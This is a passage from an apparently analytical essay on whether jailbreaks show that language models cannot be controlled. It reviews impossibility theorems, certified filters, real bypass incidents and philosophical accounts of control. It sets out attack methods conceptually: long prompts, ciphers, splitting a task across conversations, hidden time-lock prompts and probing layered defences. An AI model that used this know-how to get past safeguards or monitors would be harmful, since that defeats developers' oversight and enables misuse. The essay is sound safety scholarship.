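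On the published evidence, the Fable 5 bypass would also score zero for capability gain, because weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report. Its other scores would be mixed, but they wouldn't lift it out of the lowest ratings. The bypass was easy to discover once the press had described it, but turning the output into something useful took several manual steps. Its scope is uncertain, since the researchers showed only that it could get the model to find flaws and, in one case, exploit one. The Forum stresses that a zero doesn't make a jailbreak harmless, and leaves such cases to ordinary measures like a platform's usage policies. That would support fixing the classifier if the fix had few drawbacks, but not withdrawing the model.

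The government could still dispute the zero, because the Amazon test used only flaws that other models could find. The framework wouldn't have settled that disagreement, but it would have shown both sides what to test. CAISI could have tried the same technique on harder flaws and checked whether Fable 5 found any that other available models missed.

Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools has a drawback, because those tools include competitors' poorly defended models, such as Grok 4.5, which did badly in FAR.AI's tests. If Grok can already help with a harmful task, a jailbreak that gets the same help from a better-defended model adds little and scores low. This fairly measures what one jailbreak adds, but it gives every company a reason to point to the weakest model on the market instead of fixing its own.

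## Impossibility theorems and what they assume

Refusing every request would stop every jailbreak, so an impossibility theorem matters only if it covers models that still answer most legitimate requests. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, make the trade-off precise for guards, which are programs that pass or block each of a model's outputs. A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. A guard can be sound by blocking everything or permissive by passing everything, so the difficulty is in being exact.

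Several groups have proved limits on what certain kinds of models or filters can do. Whether such a proof applies to a real chatbot depends on its assumptions about the model, the attacker and what counts as harm.

### Behaviour that training leaves behind

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved (P₊) and one badly behaved (P₋):

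P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

The weight α is the bad component's share of the model before any prompt. Refusal training reduces α, but Wolf and colleagues proved that if α stays above zero, a long enough prompt can make the whole model behave almost as badly as the bad component alone.

The proof treats each sentence of the prompt as evidence about which component is producing the text. By Bayes' rule,

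odds of the bad component after the prompt = α / (1 − α) × P₋(prompt) / P₊(prompt)

Text that the bad component would often write and the good one rarely would therefore raises the odds. Suppose that each such sentence adds β to the logarithm of the odds. The number of sentences needed to reach even odds is then about

ln(1/α) / β

If α is one in a million and β is 1, the prompt length comes to 13.8, or about 14 sentences. Cutting α to one in a trillion only doubles the length, to 28. If α is zero, the odds stay at zero however long the prompt is.

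Some common precautions only lengthen the attack. If the developer puts a fixed safety instruction before every conversation, the attacker needs extra text roughly proportional to the instruction's length. Generating n replies and sending the user the best-behaved one adds ln(n)/β sentences to the attack, which is about seven for 1,000 replies when β is 1. In a conversation, the model's own refusals lower the odds that it will misbehave, so the attacker has to write more than a single prompt would require.

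Wolf and colleagues also tried the method on Llama 2 13B, a chat model from Meta. They couldn't extract a bad component from it, so they trained a copy to behave badly and used text from the copy as prompts. The original model began to behave badly after about three sentences, close to what their fitted values predicted. But the behaviours they tested were disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, and it may be easier to make a model rude than to make it provide weapons instructions. They also estimated that β was five times as large in the chat model as in the version without refusal training. From this they conjecture that refusal training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out with the right prompt.

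The paper's summary applies the result to any behaviour with a non-zero probability, but the theorem also requires that the bad component stay bad, and clearly different from the good one, after every possible prompt. If a model gives a harmful reply one time in a million whatever the prompt, the behaviour has a non-zero probability, yet no prompt makes it more likely. Language models give a tiny probability to almost any string of words, so almost any behaviour meets the non-zero condition, but it takes experiments to find out whether a model contains a lasting harmful component. The many-shot results suggest that adding examples to a prompt does shift models roughly as the theorem describes, although the measured curves have a different shape.

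The theorem also covers only the model itself, with fixed parameters and no limit on prompt length, so it doesn't cover a separate classifier that blocks suspicious prompts. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could in theory be a safeguard, but their formula gives a length that is enough for an attack, and a shorter prompt might also succeed. Removing dangerous material from the training data is the most direct way to aim for a weight of zero.

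### Why no program can judge every program

Another family of theorems concerns the filter and starts from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually finish running. In 1953 Henry Rice extended this result to nearly every question about what programs do.

Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program would ever delete a user's files. For any program M, we could write a new program that runs M without letting it touch any files, then deletes the user's files if M finishes. The new program deletes files exactly when M finishes, so the checker would solve Turing's halting problem. That is impossible, so no such checker exists.

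Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, applied Rice's theorem to chatbots that write code, showing that no filter can correctly judge every program by its behaviour. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, used the same theorem to show that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that its outputs meet a given standard. Newer papers extend the argument to agents. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no guardrail between an agent and a computer can block every dangerous program without also blocking safe ones, and that no finite blacklist can block every dangerous program. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) also relies on Rice's theorem.

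These proofs are about arbitrary programs. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out that Rice's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from settling a particular case. A developer needs an answer about one fixed model and can choose a design that makes the answer easier to get. For example, engineers have proved important properties of a whole operating-system kernel, even though no program can check every possible kernel. Melo and colleagues similarly argue that developers should build guarantees into a model's architecture instead of adding them to a finished model.

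Rice's theorem also assumes programs with unlimited memory and inputs of any length, but a deployed chatbot has limits on both its prompts and its replies. If it chooses from 100,000 tokens and stops after 1,000, it has about 10^5,000 possible full-length replies. Because that number is finite, a table with the correct verdict on each reply exists mathematically. This gets around the theorem but doesn't help the developer, because nobody could build the table. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, and point to malware detection as evidence that judging programs is hard anyway. The comparison is fair, but antivirus software is useful despite its mistakes.

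#### How rare the unavoidable errors can be

Amer and colleagues show that if a model can produce every possible string, a guard that judges every string correctly exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which strings the policy forbids. A ban on a list of phrases meets this condition because an algorithm can search for them, but a ban on programs that would delete files when run does not, because no algorithm can identify all such programs without error. When no algorithm can decide what the policy forbids, every guard gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many strings.

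A guard can make infinitely many errors and still rarely make one in use. For any fixed mix of outputs, such as everything a chatbot would write for its ordinary users, some finite list of strings makes up more than 99.9% of the mix. A guard that passes only the permitted strings on that list never passes a forbidden output, and it wrongly blocks a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. A guard can therefore be absolutely robust and almost completely useful, even for a policy that no algorithm can decide. But somebody has to correctly judge which strings on the list are permitted, and no single algorithm can do that for every list.

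*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) adapts a theorem of Kurt Gödel's to argue that no robust guardrails can enforce a content policy. This can't hold for every policy, because a program can enforce a list of banned phrases exactly, and a guard that blocks everything enforces any ban.

Amer and colleagues describe a way to get an exact guarantee for agents. If the harm is a specific action, such as sending a payment, a monitor that sees every action before it happens and can stop it will perfectly enforce a rule against that action, without having to predict what the agent will do later. This doesn't work when the harm lies in the text itself, as with instructions for a weapon, because the monitor would have to judge the text before delivering it.

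### Codes and tasks in pieces

Glukhov and colleagues knew that real systems have limits on length, so they proved a second theorem that allows for them. It has three assumptions:

- An encoded version of a harmful text is as harmful as the original, if the user can decode it.
- The model can apply any code that the user describes.
- The filter sees only the model's output and doesn't know which codes the user has.

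Under these assumptions, a filter has to permit every reply or none. For any reply, even a harmless-looking poem, some code turns a harmful text into exactly that reply. The user might have that code, so the filter must treat the reply as harmful.

Codes are a real weakness of filters that read only the output, but the theorem's conclusion that such filters must permit everything or nothing depends on treating every imaginable code as equally likely to be in use. If a code is just a table that pairs one recipe with one poem, the recipe is already in the table, and a user who can decode the poem didn't need the model. A general-purpose cipher avoids this problem, but its output usually looks scrambled, and a developer can block scrambled text, though this inconveniences some legitimate users. The attacker also has to tell the model which code to use, and a classifier that reads the whole exchange,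 as Anthropic's later classifiers do, can check that request.

The paper's other argument, which is harder to rebut, is that a user can divide a forbidden task into parts that are harmless on their own, ask for each part in a separate conversation, and combine the answers. A filter that judges one answer at a time can't prevent this, however accurate it is, because each answer is permitted. The attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign got past Claude's refusals partly in this way.

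The attack succeeds only if the user can work out how the parts fit together and nobody reviews the conversations as a set. A trained programmer may find the first condition easy to meet, but a complete novice trying to make a chemical weapon probably won't. The second condition no longer holds if the developer monitors whole accounts, unless the attacker spreads the questions over several accounts or companies. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem, using access controls and user monitoring, and should not expect better classifiers alone to solve it.

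### Prompts that only a stronger model can read

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that some models can't be protected by a filter that runs much faster than the model itself. An attacker can make such a model produce harmful output with prompts that no such filter can tell apart from innocent ones.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a piece of cryptography that is quick to make and slow to solve. The maker multiplies two secret prime numbers to get n, picks a number r, and publishes both n and r. The solution is

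r^(2^t) mod n

which means the remainder after dividing r^(2^t) by n. Anyone else has to square r and take the remainder t times in a row, and as far as anyone knows, extra computers don't speed this up. The maker can take a shortcut. With primes 7 and 11, n is 77. Let r be 2 and t be 10, so that the exponent is 2^10, or 1,024. Because the maker knows the primes, the maker can divide the exponent by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 and keep only the remainder, 4. The solution is then 2^4 = 16. Ten rounds of squaring give the same answer. With primes hundreds of digits long and a large t, the difference in effort becomes enormous.

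In the construction by Ball and colleagues, the attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key, and hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in ordinary-looking text. Programs that generate text normally use random numbers to choose among likely words, and the attacker replaces those numbers with the hidden message. The powerful model recovers the message from the choice of words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution the text looks innocent.

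A filter that rejects every prompt would be safe, so the theorem requires the filter to pass innocent prompts with high probability. It also assumes that the filter can't look inside the model and is much faster than the model. The speed assumption is realistic because companies want filters that use little compute. Ball and colleagues also argue that a filter as strong as the model would itself need safeguards.

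The theorem differs most from real chatbots in its model, which Ball and colleagues built to look for hidden messages and act on them. They haven't shown that a commercial model works this way, and they accept that the behaviour may be "contrived". But they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, such as one in 2016 that took more than $60 million from users of the Ethereum network. That is a good reason to take the theorem seriously as a warning, and cipher attacks are already a milder version of the problem.

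The constructed model also has no refusal training. The theorem doesn't rule out a model that decrypts the request and then refuses it, which would be safe. It also doesn't cover classifiers that read a model's activations, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic now use, because these have access to the model's internals. Ball and colleagues would probably agree, since they conclude that safety has to come partly from inside the model.

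Ball and colleagues also proved a theorem about output filters, which holds even for filters that run longer than the model. In the theorem, the harmful meaning is locked in a puzzle that would take far longer to solve than the model took to write the text. This describes an output whose danger nobody can recognise in time, such as a business plan with a hidden harmful effect. It doesn't fit the case of a person who wants to follow instructions from a chatbot, because a filter can read any instructions that the person can read. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise.

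Other results assume that the model secretly cooperates with the attacker. If the two share a secret key, no filter with a realistic amount of computing power can detect their messages. That would be a serious problem for a company using a sabotaged model, but the assumption doesn't fit a company that trains its own model to refuse.

### Theorems from geometry and calculus

The repeated failure of defences for image classifiers led Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, to ask whether geometry made it unavoidable. In their simplest case, each picture is a point on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. They choose a class of pictures to which the classifier assigns at most half of the surface. A random picture from this class is then either misclassified or within a distance ε of a point that the classifier labels differently, with probability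 at least

1 − V × √(π/8) × e^(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

Here V compares the class's density at its densest point with the density it would have if it were spread evenly over the sphere.

In high dimensions, if a region covers half of a sphere, nearly all the rest of the sphere lies very close to it. The proof applies this to the region outside the chosen class, which covers at least half of the sphere, so nearly every point inside the class is close to the outside. In 3,072 dimensions, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture, fewer than one picture in seven million is safe from a change of size 0.1 if the class is spread evenly (V = 1).

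The result depends heavily on V. If V is ten million, the formula gives a probability below zero, so it guarantees nothing. Real pictures are far from evenly spread, because neighbouring pixels tend to match and most random patterns of pixels look like noise. Shafahi and colleagues illustrated this by enlarging pictures of handwritten digits, replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones. This multiplied the number of dimensions, but the limit on robustness stayed the same relative to the size of the picture. They concluded that the question in their title is ill-posed, since the answer depends on the pictures, the attacker and the way of measuring a small change. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) summarises later work showing that adversarial examples are avoidable when each class is concentrated in a small enough region. People are also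 evidence against a universal law, since they seem to be robust classifiers with few errors, as *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) notes.

The theorem fits jailbreaks poorly because it relies on a limit to the size of the attacker's change, and someone attacking a chatbot can rewrite the whole request. But one of the ways around the theorem that Shafahi and colleagues list also applies to chatbots. A classifier that may answer "don't know" can leave most of the space unlabelled and avoid the theorem. This only partly helps with images, since an attacker can still do damage by altering pictures so that the classifier answers "don't know". A chatbot's equivalent is refusal, and nobody gains much by getting their own harmless request refused, but relying on refusal leads to over-refusal.

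*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) treats the model as a real-analytic function, one so smooth that its values on any small region determine its values everywhere in a connected space. Under this assumption, the paper proves that no setting of the model's parameters can make it match one such function exactly on harmful inputs and a different one exactly on benign inputs.

The theorem depends mainly on requiring exact values. The function 1/(1 + e^(−20x)) is real-analytic, so it can't equal 0 throughout one region and 1 throughout another. But it is within about two billionths of 0 at x = −1 and of 1 at x = 1, and a developer would be very happy with errors that small. The theorem also assumes regions of continuous inputs, whereas a chatbot user can send only discrete tokens.

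### A guarantee against added text

Proofs can also favour the defender. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces a defence called erase-and-check against attacks that add tokens to a harmful request, such as adversarial suffixes. Erase-and-check removes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a chosen limit d. A safety filter checks the full prompt and each shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, the system rejects the prompt.

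The guarantee follows almost immediately. Suppose that the filter recognises a harmful request, and an attacker adds a suffix of at most d tokens. One of the shortened versions is then the original request, so the filter flags it, whatever the suffix says. The developer doesn't have to predict the attack or test against it. On average over a set of harmful requests,

detection rate under attack ≥ the filter's detection rate on the plain requests

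With Meta's Llama 2 as the filter, the system was guaranteed to detect 92% of 520 harmful requests. With a limit of 20 tokens, it also passed 97% of safe prompts. DistilBERT, a small classifier trained for the task, detected all 120 harmful requests in its test and was up to 20 times faster. Because the test had only 120 requests, the classifier's true miss rate could still be as high as about 2.5%.

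Costs rise quickly when the attacker can put the tokens elsewhere. For a prompt of 100 tokens, the approximate number of checks is:

| Where the attacker adds tokens | Limit | Versions to check |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 tokens | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 20 tokens | 2,000 |
| Scattered anywhere | 6 tokens | 1.3 billion |

Even with the experiment's small classifier and short prompts, checking for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt. More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm. If the filter independently made an error on 0.1% of the versions of a safe prompt, it would reject 2% of safe prompts with 21 checks and 86% with 2,000. Real errors overlap, so the effect is smaller, but the Llama 2 filter's accuracy on safe prompts did fall faster when the tokens could go anywhere.

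The guarantee holds only up to the token limit, and many-shot prompts can be thousands of times longer than 20 tokens. It also doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the request, encodes it or divides it into parts, because then no shortened version of the prompt contains the plain request. The 92% applies to openly harmful requests from one published set, and an attacker can look for requests that the filter misses to begin with. Kumar and colleagues' proof is valid, but it doesn't cover most of the attacks that now beat the best-defended chatbots.

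### Which kinds of robustness remain possible

The theorems differ in which standard of robustness they rule out, and for which systems.

| Result | Absolute robustness | Statistical robustness | Cost robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues, long prompts | Impossible for a model on its own, if a lasting harmful component remains | Impossible against attackers who can imitate that component | Open, since a working prompt can be short but hard to find |
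| Amer and colleagues, undecidable policies | Possible, with some over-refusal | Possible | Open |
| Glukhov and colleagues, codes | Impossible for a useful filter that sees only outputs, if any code may be in use | Open | Open |
| Ball and colleagues, prompt filters | Impossible for specially built models behind fast filters | Impossible for the same models | Impossible for the same models |
| Shafahi and colleagues, images | Impossible for classes that are spread out enough | Impossible for the same classes | Open |
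| *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, smoothness | Impossible only if the model must meet both demands exactly | Open | Open |

The theorem by Ball and colleagues is the most damaging where it applies. It rules out all three standards, but only for models of a kind that no company is known to have released. For those models, a filter that passes 99% of innocent prompts would also pass about 99% of the hidden harmful ones, which an attacker can make with little computation.

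The result by Wolf and colleagues is the most relevant to ordinary chatbots, because refusal training seems to reduce harmful behaviour without removing it. The result nearly rules out cost robustness for open-weight models, since an attacker can train a badly behaved copy and use it to find prompts that work on the original. But that attacker doesn't need the prompts, because they could remove the refusals and use the copy directly. For a closed model, the attacker would have to build an imitation from outside and get the resulting prompts past the classifiers, and the theorem gives no estimate of what that would cost.

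Shafahi and colleagues say that adversarial examples may exist but be too hard to compute. The undecidability results don't account for the effort an attack takes. In the results about programs without resource limits, the unavoidable mistakes may involve strings that no user would send or receive.

Some useful systems can't be broken by attackers, and none of these theorems shows otherwise. For example, a helpline that matches each question to one of 500 human-checked answers is useful and can't give anyone a recipe for a weapon. Glukhov and colleagues discuss limiting a model to pre-approved outputs of this kind and note how restrictive that is. A general-purpose chatbot has to write new text about nearly anything, and these papers leave open whether absolute robustness is possible for such a system.

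## Whether the record shows that models cannot be controlled

No theorem settles whether a general-purpose chatbot could resist every jailbreak, so a claim that such models are uncontrollable has to draw on the record of broken systems. In its simplest form, the argument runs:

1. Attackers have jailbroken every system they seriously tried to break.
2. Therefore attackers can jailbreak every possible useful system.
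3. A developer who can't rule out jailbreaks doesn't control how the model behaves.
4. Therefore such models are uncontrollable in principle.

Someone can accept the record of jailbreaks and still reject the conclusion that models cannot be controlled. That conclusion generalises from the systems that have been tested to all systems, and whether jailbreaks amount to a loss of control depends on what "control" means.

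### From tested systems to all systems

The historical claim is close to true, but the word "seriously" can make it true by definition. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks, but someone who believes the claim could reply that attacks fixed in advance aren't serious. If they can dismiss every such result by saying the attackers didn't try hard enough, no evidence could count against the claim. A fair version would set the amount of effort beforehand, for instance 500 hours of work by experts who know the design. AISI's published times are all far shorter than that, so the claim would hold for the systems it tested.

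Even a perfect record supports a prediction much better than a universal claim. Suppose attackers have broken all n systems they tried, and that beforehand every possible share of breakable systems, from none to all, seemed equally likely. The chance that they will also break all of the next m systems is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 30 broken systems, the chance of breaking the next one is 31/32, or 97%. The chance of breaking all of the next 1,000 is 31/1,031, or 3%. Nearly all the tested systems are language models that learned to refuse in similar ways, so they aren't random draws from one population, as the formula assumes. The next such model is therefore even more likely to be broken than the formula implies, but the record is weak evidence about designs that nobody has built.

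Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who believes that nobody can fully control advanced AI, quotes two objections to this kind of inference in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, points out that a claim of impossibility covers every approach anyone will ever think of, so one counterexample refutes it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argues that early failures are weak evidence of difficulty unless they produce a proof of impossibility. He adds that clean algorithmic problems are usually solved within ten years or proved impossible.

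Both men were writing about giving AI the right aims, not about jailbreaks. Applied to robustness, Christiano's rule of thumb is awkward for optimists, since researchers have known since 2013 that image classifiers have adversarial examples and still have neither a solution nor a general proof that none exists. But he also says that a problem with no clean solution may turn out to be a long list of fairly easy tasks, which reasonably describes patching, classifiers and account-level monitoring.

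### Shallow alignment

The generalisation is more convincing if something explains why the weakness keeps coming back. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and Millière (2025) argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that the most stubborn jailbreaks set these norms against each other, for example by making a refusal look like a failure to help someone who deserves it. Confidence tricksters do the same to people, but an employee whose supposed colleague urgently needs a password can stop and think about which obligation matters more. According to Millière, refusal training doesn't give a model this ability. It strengthens habits of response to particular kinds of prompt, and the model follows whichever habit the wording triggers most strongly.

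He cites evidence that this training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply and leaves the model's underlying abilities in place. Developers can patch each attack as it appears, but they stay "one step behind determined adversaries". Reasoning before answering has not solved the problem either. In his examples, DeepSeek R1's reasoning sometimes included a safety concern, but the model still gave the harmful answer.

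The account fits the 2025 espionage campaign, in which the attackers presented their work as legitimate security testing. It explains other attacks less well. Boundary Point Jailbreaking got past Anthropic's classifiers with text found by an automated search, although Millière thinks a dedicated classifier can easily catch attacks made of strange text. He tested only a handful of attacks, all on one model. He also concluded that a determined attacker could fairly easily get harmful output from any model of the time. This is no longer true of the best-defended models when the request is about biological weapons.

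Millière attributes the weakness to existing training methods and doesn't think it is permanent. He sees promise in deliberative alignment, an OpenAI technique that teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it replies. In a test with the most effective known jailbreaks, 28% of attacks still succeeded against OpenAI's o1, which had this training. He nevertheless argues that developers should aim for models that resist manipulation better than people do. His explanation is a good reason to expect more jailbreaks of models trained with current methods, but not to think that every possible model shares the weakness.

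### One success against many defences

An attacker needs only one attack that works, so a defender has to stop them all. If a defence faces 100 different kinds of attack and has an independent 99% chance of stopping each, the chance that it stops them all is 0.99^100, or about 37%. This asymmetry explains much of the record, and it will remain as models improve.

Developers respond by layering defenses. Suppose that three independent layers each let through one in 100 variants of a harmful request. An attacker who can't tell which layer blocked a message needs about a million tries on average to get past all three. An attacker who can tell, and who can change what that layer caught without undoing progress against the others, needs about 300. Real attackers fall somewhere in between. Layers therefore protect much better when the system reveals little about why it refused.

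A developer can publish how a defence works and still not tell each user which part of it caught them. Withholding that detail therefore need not be security by obscurity, which Millière notes that security experts widely reject because it prevents proper auditing. When OpenAI released some of its safety classifiers in 2025, Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute told Fortune (2025) that sharing defences may cause short-term pain but makes them harder to get around in the long run. He added that OpenAI has other safeguards and probably considers the risk to its main models low.

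Monitoring reverses the asymmetry between attackers and defenders, because the monitoring team needs to notice only one of the attempts an attacker makes while searching for a jailbreak. It does little, though, against somebody who already has a jailbreak that works.

AISI's view that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on developers' effort also counts against treating the weakness as a fixed fact about language models. One model took an expert ten minutes to jailbreak and a later one took seven hours, which is hard to explain if effort made no difference. AISI's evidence therefore undermines the claim that jailbreaks are always easy. It doesn't settle whether they are always possible, because developers could keep making attacks harder forever without making them impossible.

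### Cases for uncontrollability that need no jailbreaks

Yampolskiy reaches his conclusion by another route. He asks how people can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence, and imagines four ways a self-driving car might respond to a passenger who wants it to stop:

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
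- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it waits for no order and stops at the gym, because it has worked out that exercise would do the passenger good.

He argues that none of these guarantees people both safety and control. Explicit control fails on the order "Disobey!", which a machine can't obey without disobeying. Delegated control puts the machine in charge. The other two trade some safety for some control.

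The "Disobey!" order proves little, because people can't follow it either and employers still control their staff. The trade-off is a more serious point, but Yampolskiy accepts that a system with limited capability and autonomy could be very useful and pose only limited risk. He also calls a program that plays noughts and crosses fully controllable. He is mainly concerned with the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, so theorems about that case don't automatically apply to a chatbot.

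His argument about malicious users is more relevant to jailbreaks. He says that if an AI is safe from control by malicious people, everyone else also loses the freedom to use it as they like, and if it isn't, malicious people can misuse it. Over-refusal is a mild form of the first problem, and jailbreaks are a form of the second. But developers can choose a level of restriction between these extremes, and can vary it for different users, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

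Yampolskiy's best reason for demanding certainty is that nobody can learn from an extinction. If a system had a one-in-a-million chance of causing one each day, the chance over a century would be 3.6%, so even a failure rate that would be excellent for a chatbot would be far too high for such a system. Taylor & Francis' *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled* reports that his 2024 book calls for nobody to develop AI without proof that people can control it. The extinction argument supports this demand, which is easier to defend than the claim that control is impossible because it requires only that the proof is missing and the possible harm is great enough. Jailbreaks add little to the case for the demand, since nobody claims to have such a proof for today's models.

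The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that no one can verify what a model has learned. Suppose a model refuses every weapons request in a test. Its behaviour fits the rule "always refuse" and the rule "refuse until next March, then help" equally well, as it does infinitely many others like the second. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Scientific American, 2025), he concludes that safety testing can at best create an illusion that developers have solved the problem.

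This is a version of an old puzzle about induction that Nelson Goodman made famous, and it applies to bridges and people too. Even a long list of bad rules can have a low total probability. If the first bad rule has a probability of 0.5%, the second 0.25%, and each later one half that of the one before, infinitely many of them add up to only 1%.

Jailbreaks make Arvan's argument stronger for language models than for bridges. Nobody has found a bridge that starts obeying a different rule after a certain date, but attackers keep finding inputs on which a model that passed its tests behaves differently. So passing a test is weaker evidence about a model than about a bridge, especially when people are looking for exceptions. A developer who can't verify that a model will always behave well may still be able to limit the damage when it doesn't, though whether that amounts to control is a separate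 question.

### Three meanings of control

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) is an influential account of why control matters. Matthias holds that a person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives. With an ordinary product, the operating manual transfers control from the maker to the user by stating what the product will do. For example, the user is responsible if a candle burns a house down in normal use, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

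Machines that learn upset this arrangement, because neither their makers nor their users can predict what they will do. In one of his examples, an executive misses an important meeting because a lift that adapts to passenger traffic keeps him waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and nobody has enough control over the lift to deserve the blame.

If control means excluding every failure, no developer has shown that it controls a current chatbot. By that standard, car makers and drug companies don't control their products either, so it wouldn't distinguish AI from other products. Matthias seems at first to hold this strict view when he writes that even if 97% of lifts work almost perfectly, the statistic is no guarantee against errors and doesn't help to decide who is responsible. But he also says that a traditional programmer controls the machine in every detail, and that programmer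 makes mistakes too. The difference is that people can always find and fix those mistakes.

A second meaning of control is keeping failures rare. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses a standard of this kind, since it allows the company to release a highly capable model once it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. Matthias's objection to statistics has some force here, because attackers search for the inputs on which a model fails, whereas passengers don't search for the one combination of buttons that jams a lift. A model can therefore fail rarely for ordinary users but often for attackers, and a developer who claims control in this sense has to say how much effort an attacker would need to make the model fail.

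Control can also mean being able to detect a failure, correct it and, if necessary, withdraw the model. This is closest to the kind of control Matthias's programmer had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* likewise presents his argument as being about people becoming less able to control machines directly or intervene in what they do.

| Meaning of control | Closed model | Open-weight model |
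|---|---|---|
| Exclude every failure | Nobody has shown this for a general-purpose chatbot | Nobody has shown this, and users can remove the refusals |
| Keep failures rare | Achievable for ordinary users, and for some subjects against all but skilled attackers | Achievable only among people who leave the safeguards in place |
| Detect, correct and withdraw | Achievable if the developer notices in time | Not achievable for copies that people run themselves |

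Anthropic has used all three powers in the last row. It detected the espionage campaign, trained a new classifier after the Amazon bypass and switched off Fable 5. The weak point is time. If a jailbreak produces r successes a day and the developer takes t days to notice and fix it, attackers get about

r × t

successes first. Two a day for ten days makes 20. That may be tolerable if each success is a fraudulent email, but a single success could be too many if it helps someone start an epidemic. Correction can't take back an answer that someone has already saved. For the most dangerous subjects, then, the ability to intervene has to come with strong safeguards beforehand.

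The developer of an open-weight model can't patch or recall the copies people have downloaded, or see how they use them. In this sense, developers largely can't control such models. But this has little to do with jailbreaks, because a user who can retrain the model to stop refusing doesn't need one. Removing dangerous material from the training data gives the developer some lasting influence over the model's capabilities, but not over how people use it.

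Later philosophers have described control in ways that don't require perfect prediction. Santoni de Sio and a co-author (2021) connect responsibility gaps with "meaningful human control". In their account, a system is under control if it responds to the right human reasons and if somebody involved in designing or using it understands it well enough to answer for it. A successful jailbreak breaks the first condition for as long as it works, because the model then serves the attacker's purposes, but the second condition can still hold.

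Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. Jailbreaks fit this view better than Matthias's lift does. The attacker intends the result, and the developer chose to release a model with a known kind of weakness, so the developer can be to blame for a jailbreak even if it can't prevent every one. Even Matthias allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling an unpredictable lift without a proper warning.

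### Preventing harm outside the model

Even perfect control over a model's refusals would not let a developer control misuse, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). A phishing email may be an ordinary message about a deadline with a link in it. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which is never shown to the model. A model could refuse to write such emails only by refusing to write ordinary ones too, so a criminal needs no jailbreak to get one.

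They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They also see monitoring as a possible advantage of closed models. An analyst who reviews hundreds of requests from one account, perhaps after an attack, has far more evidence than a model judging one request. When they wrote, however, developers had published too little to show how well this worked. They suggest that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to monitor and report misuse. That would allow some control over open-weight models that people use through a hosting company, but not over copies on private machines.

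If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, jailbreaks matter less than supporters of the uncontrollability argument assume, because breaking a model's refusals is only one way to misuse it and many defences don't depend on those refusals. But their position also partly supports the argument, since it means that developers can't prevent misuse by improving their models alone.

A reply called *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) accepts much of this but objects to the blanket claim. It argues that some safety measures make sense inside the model and others outside it, and that developing safe AI takes skill in choosing between them. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make an exception for sexual images of children, which are harmful regardless of how they are used.

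The case for defences inside the model has also become stronger since 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that models gave would-be bioterrorists information they could already find online, and that the laboratory work was the hard part. A refusal does more good when the model could otherwise supply a scarce skill, as Anthropic says Mythos 5 can in hacking. Defences outside the model still matter, because people can repair a flaw in their software whether or not anyone jailbreaks the model that found it.

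### Failures with no attacker

In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to do something its developer doesn't want. A model can also act outside its instructions without anyone trying to make it do so. An expert report summarised in CFG's *We have no Science of safe AI* separates these problems, treating malicious use as its own category and listing loss of control over autonomous systems under malfunctions.

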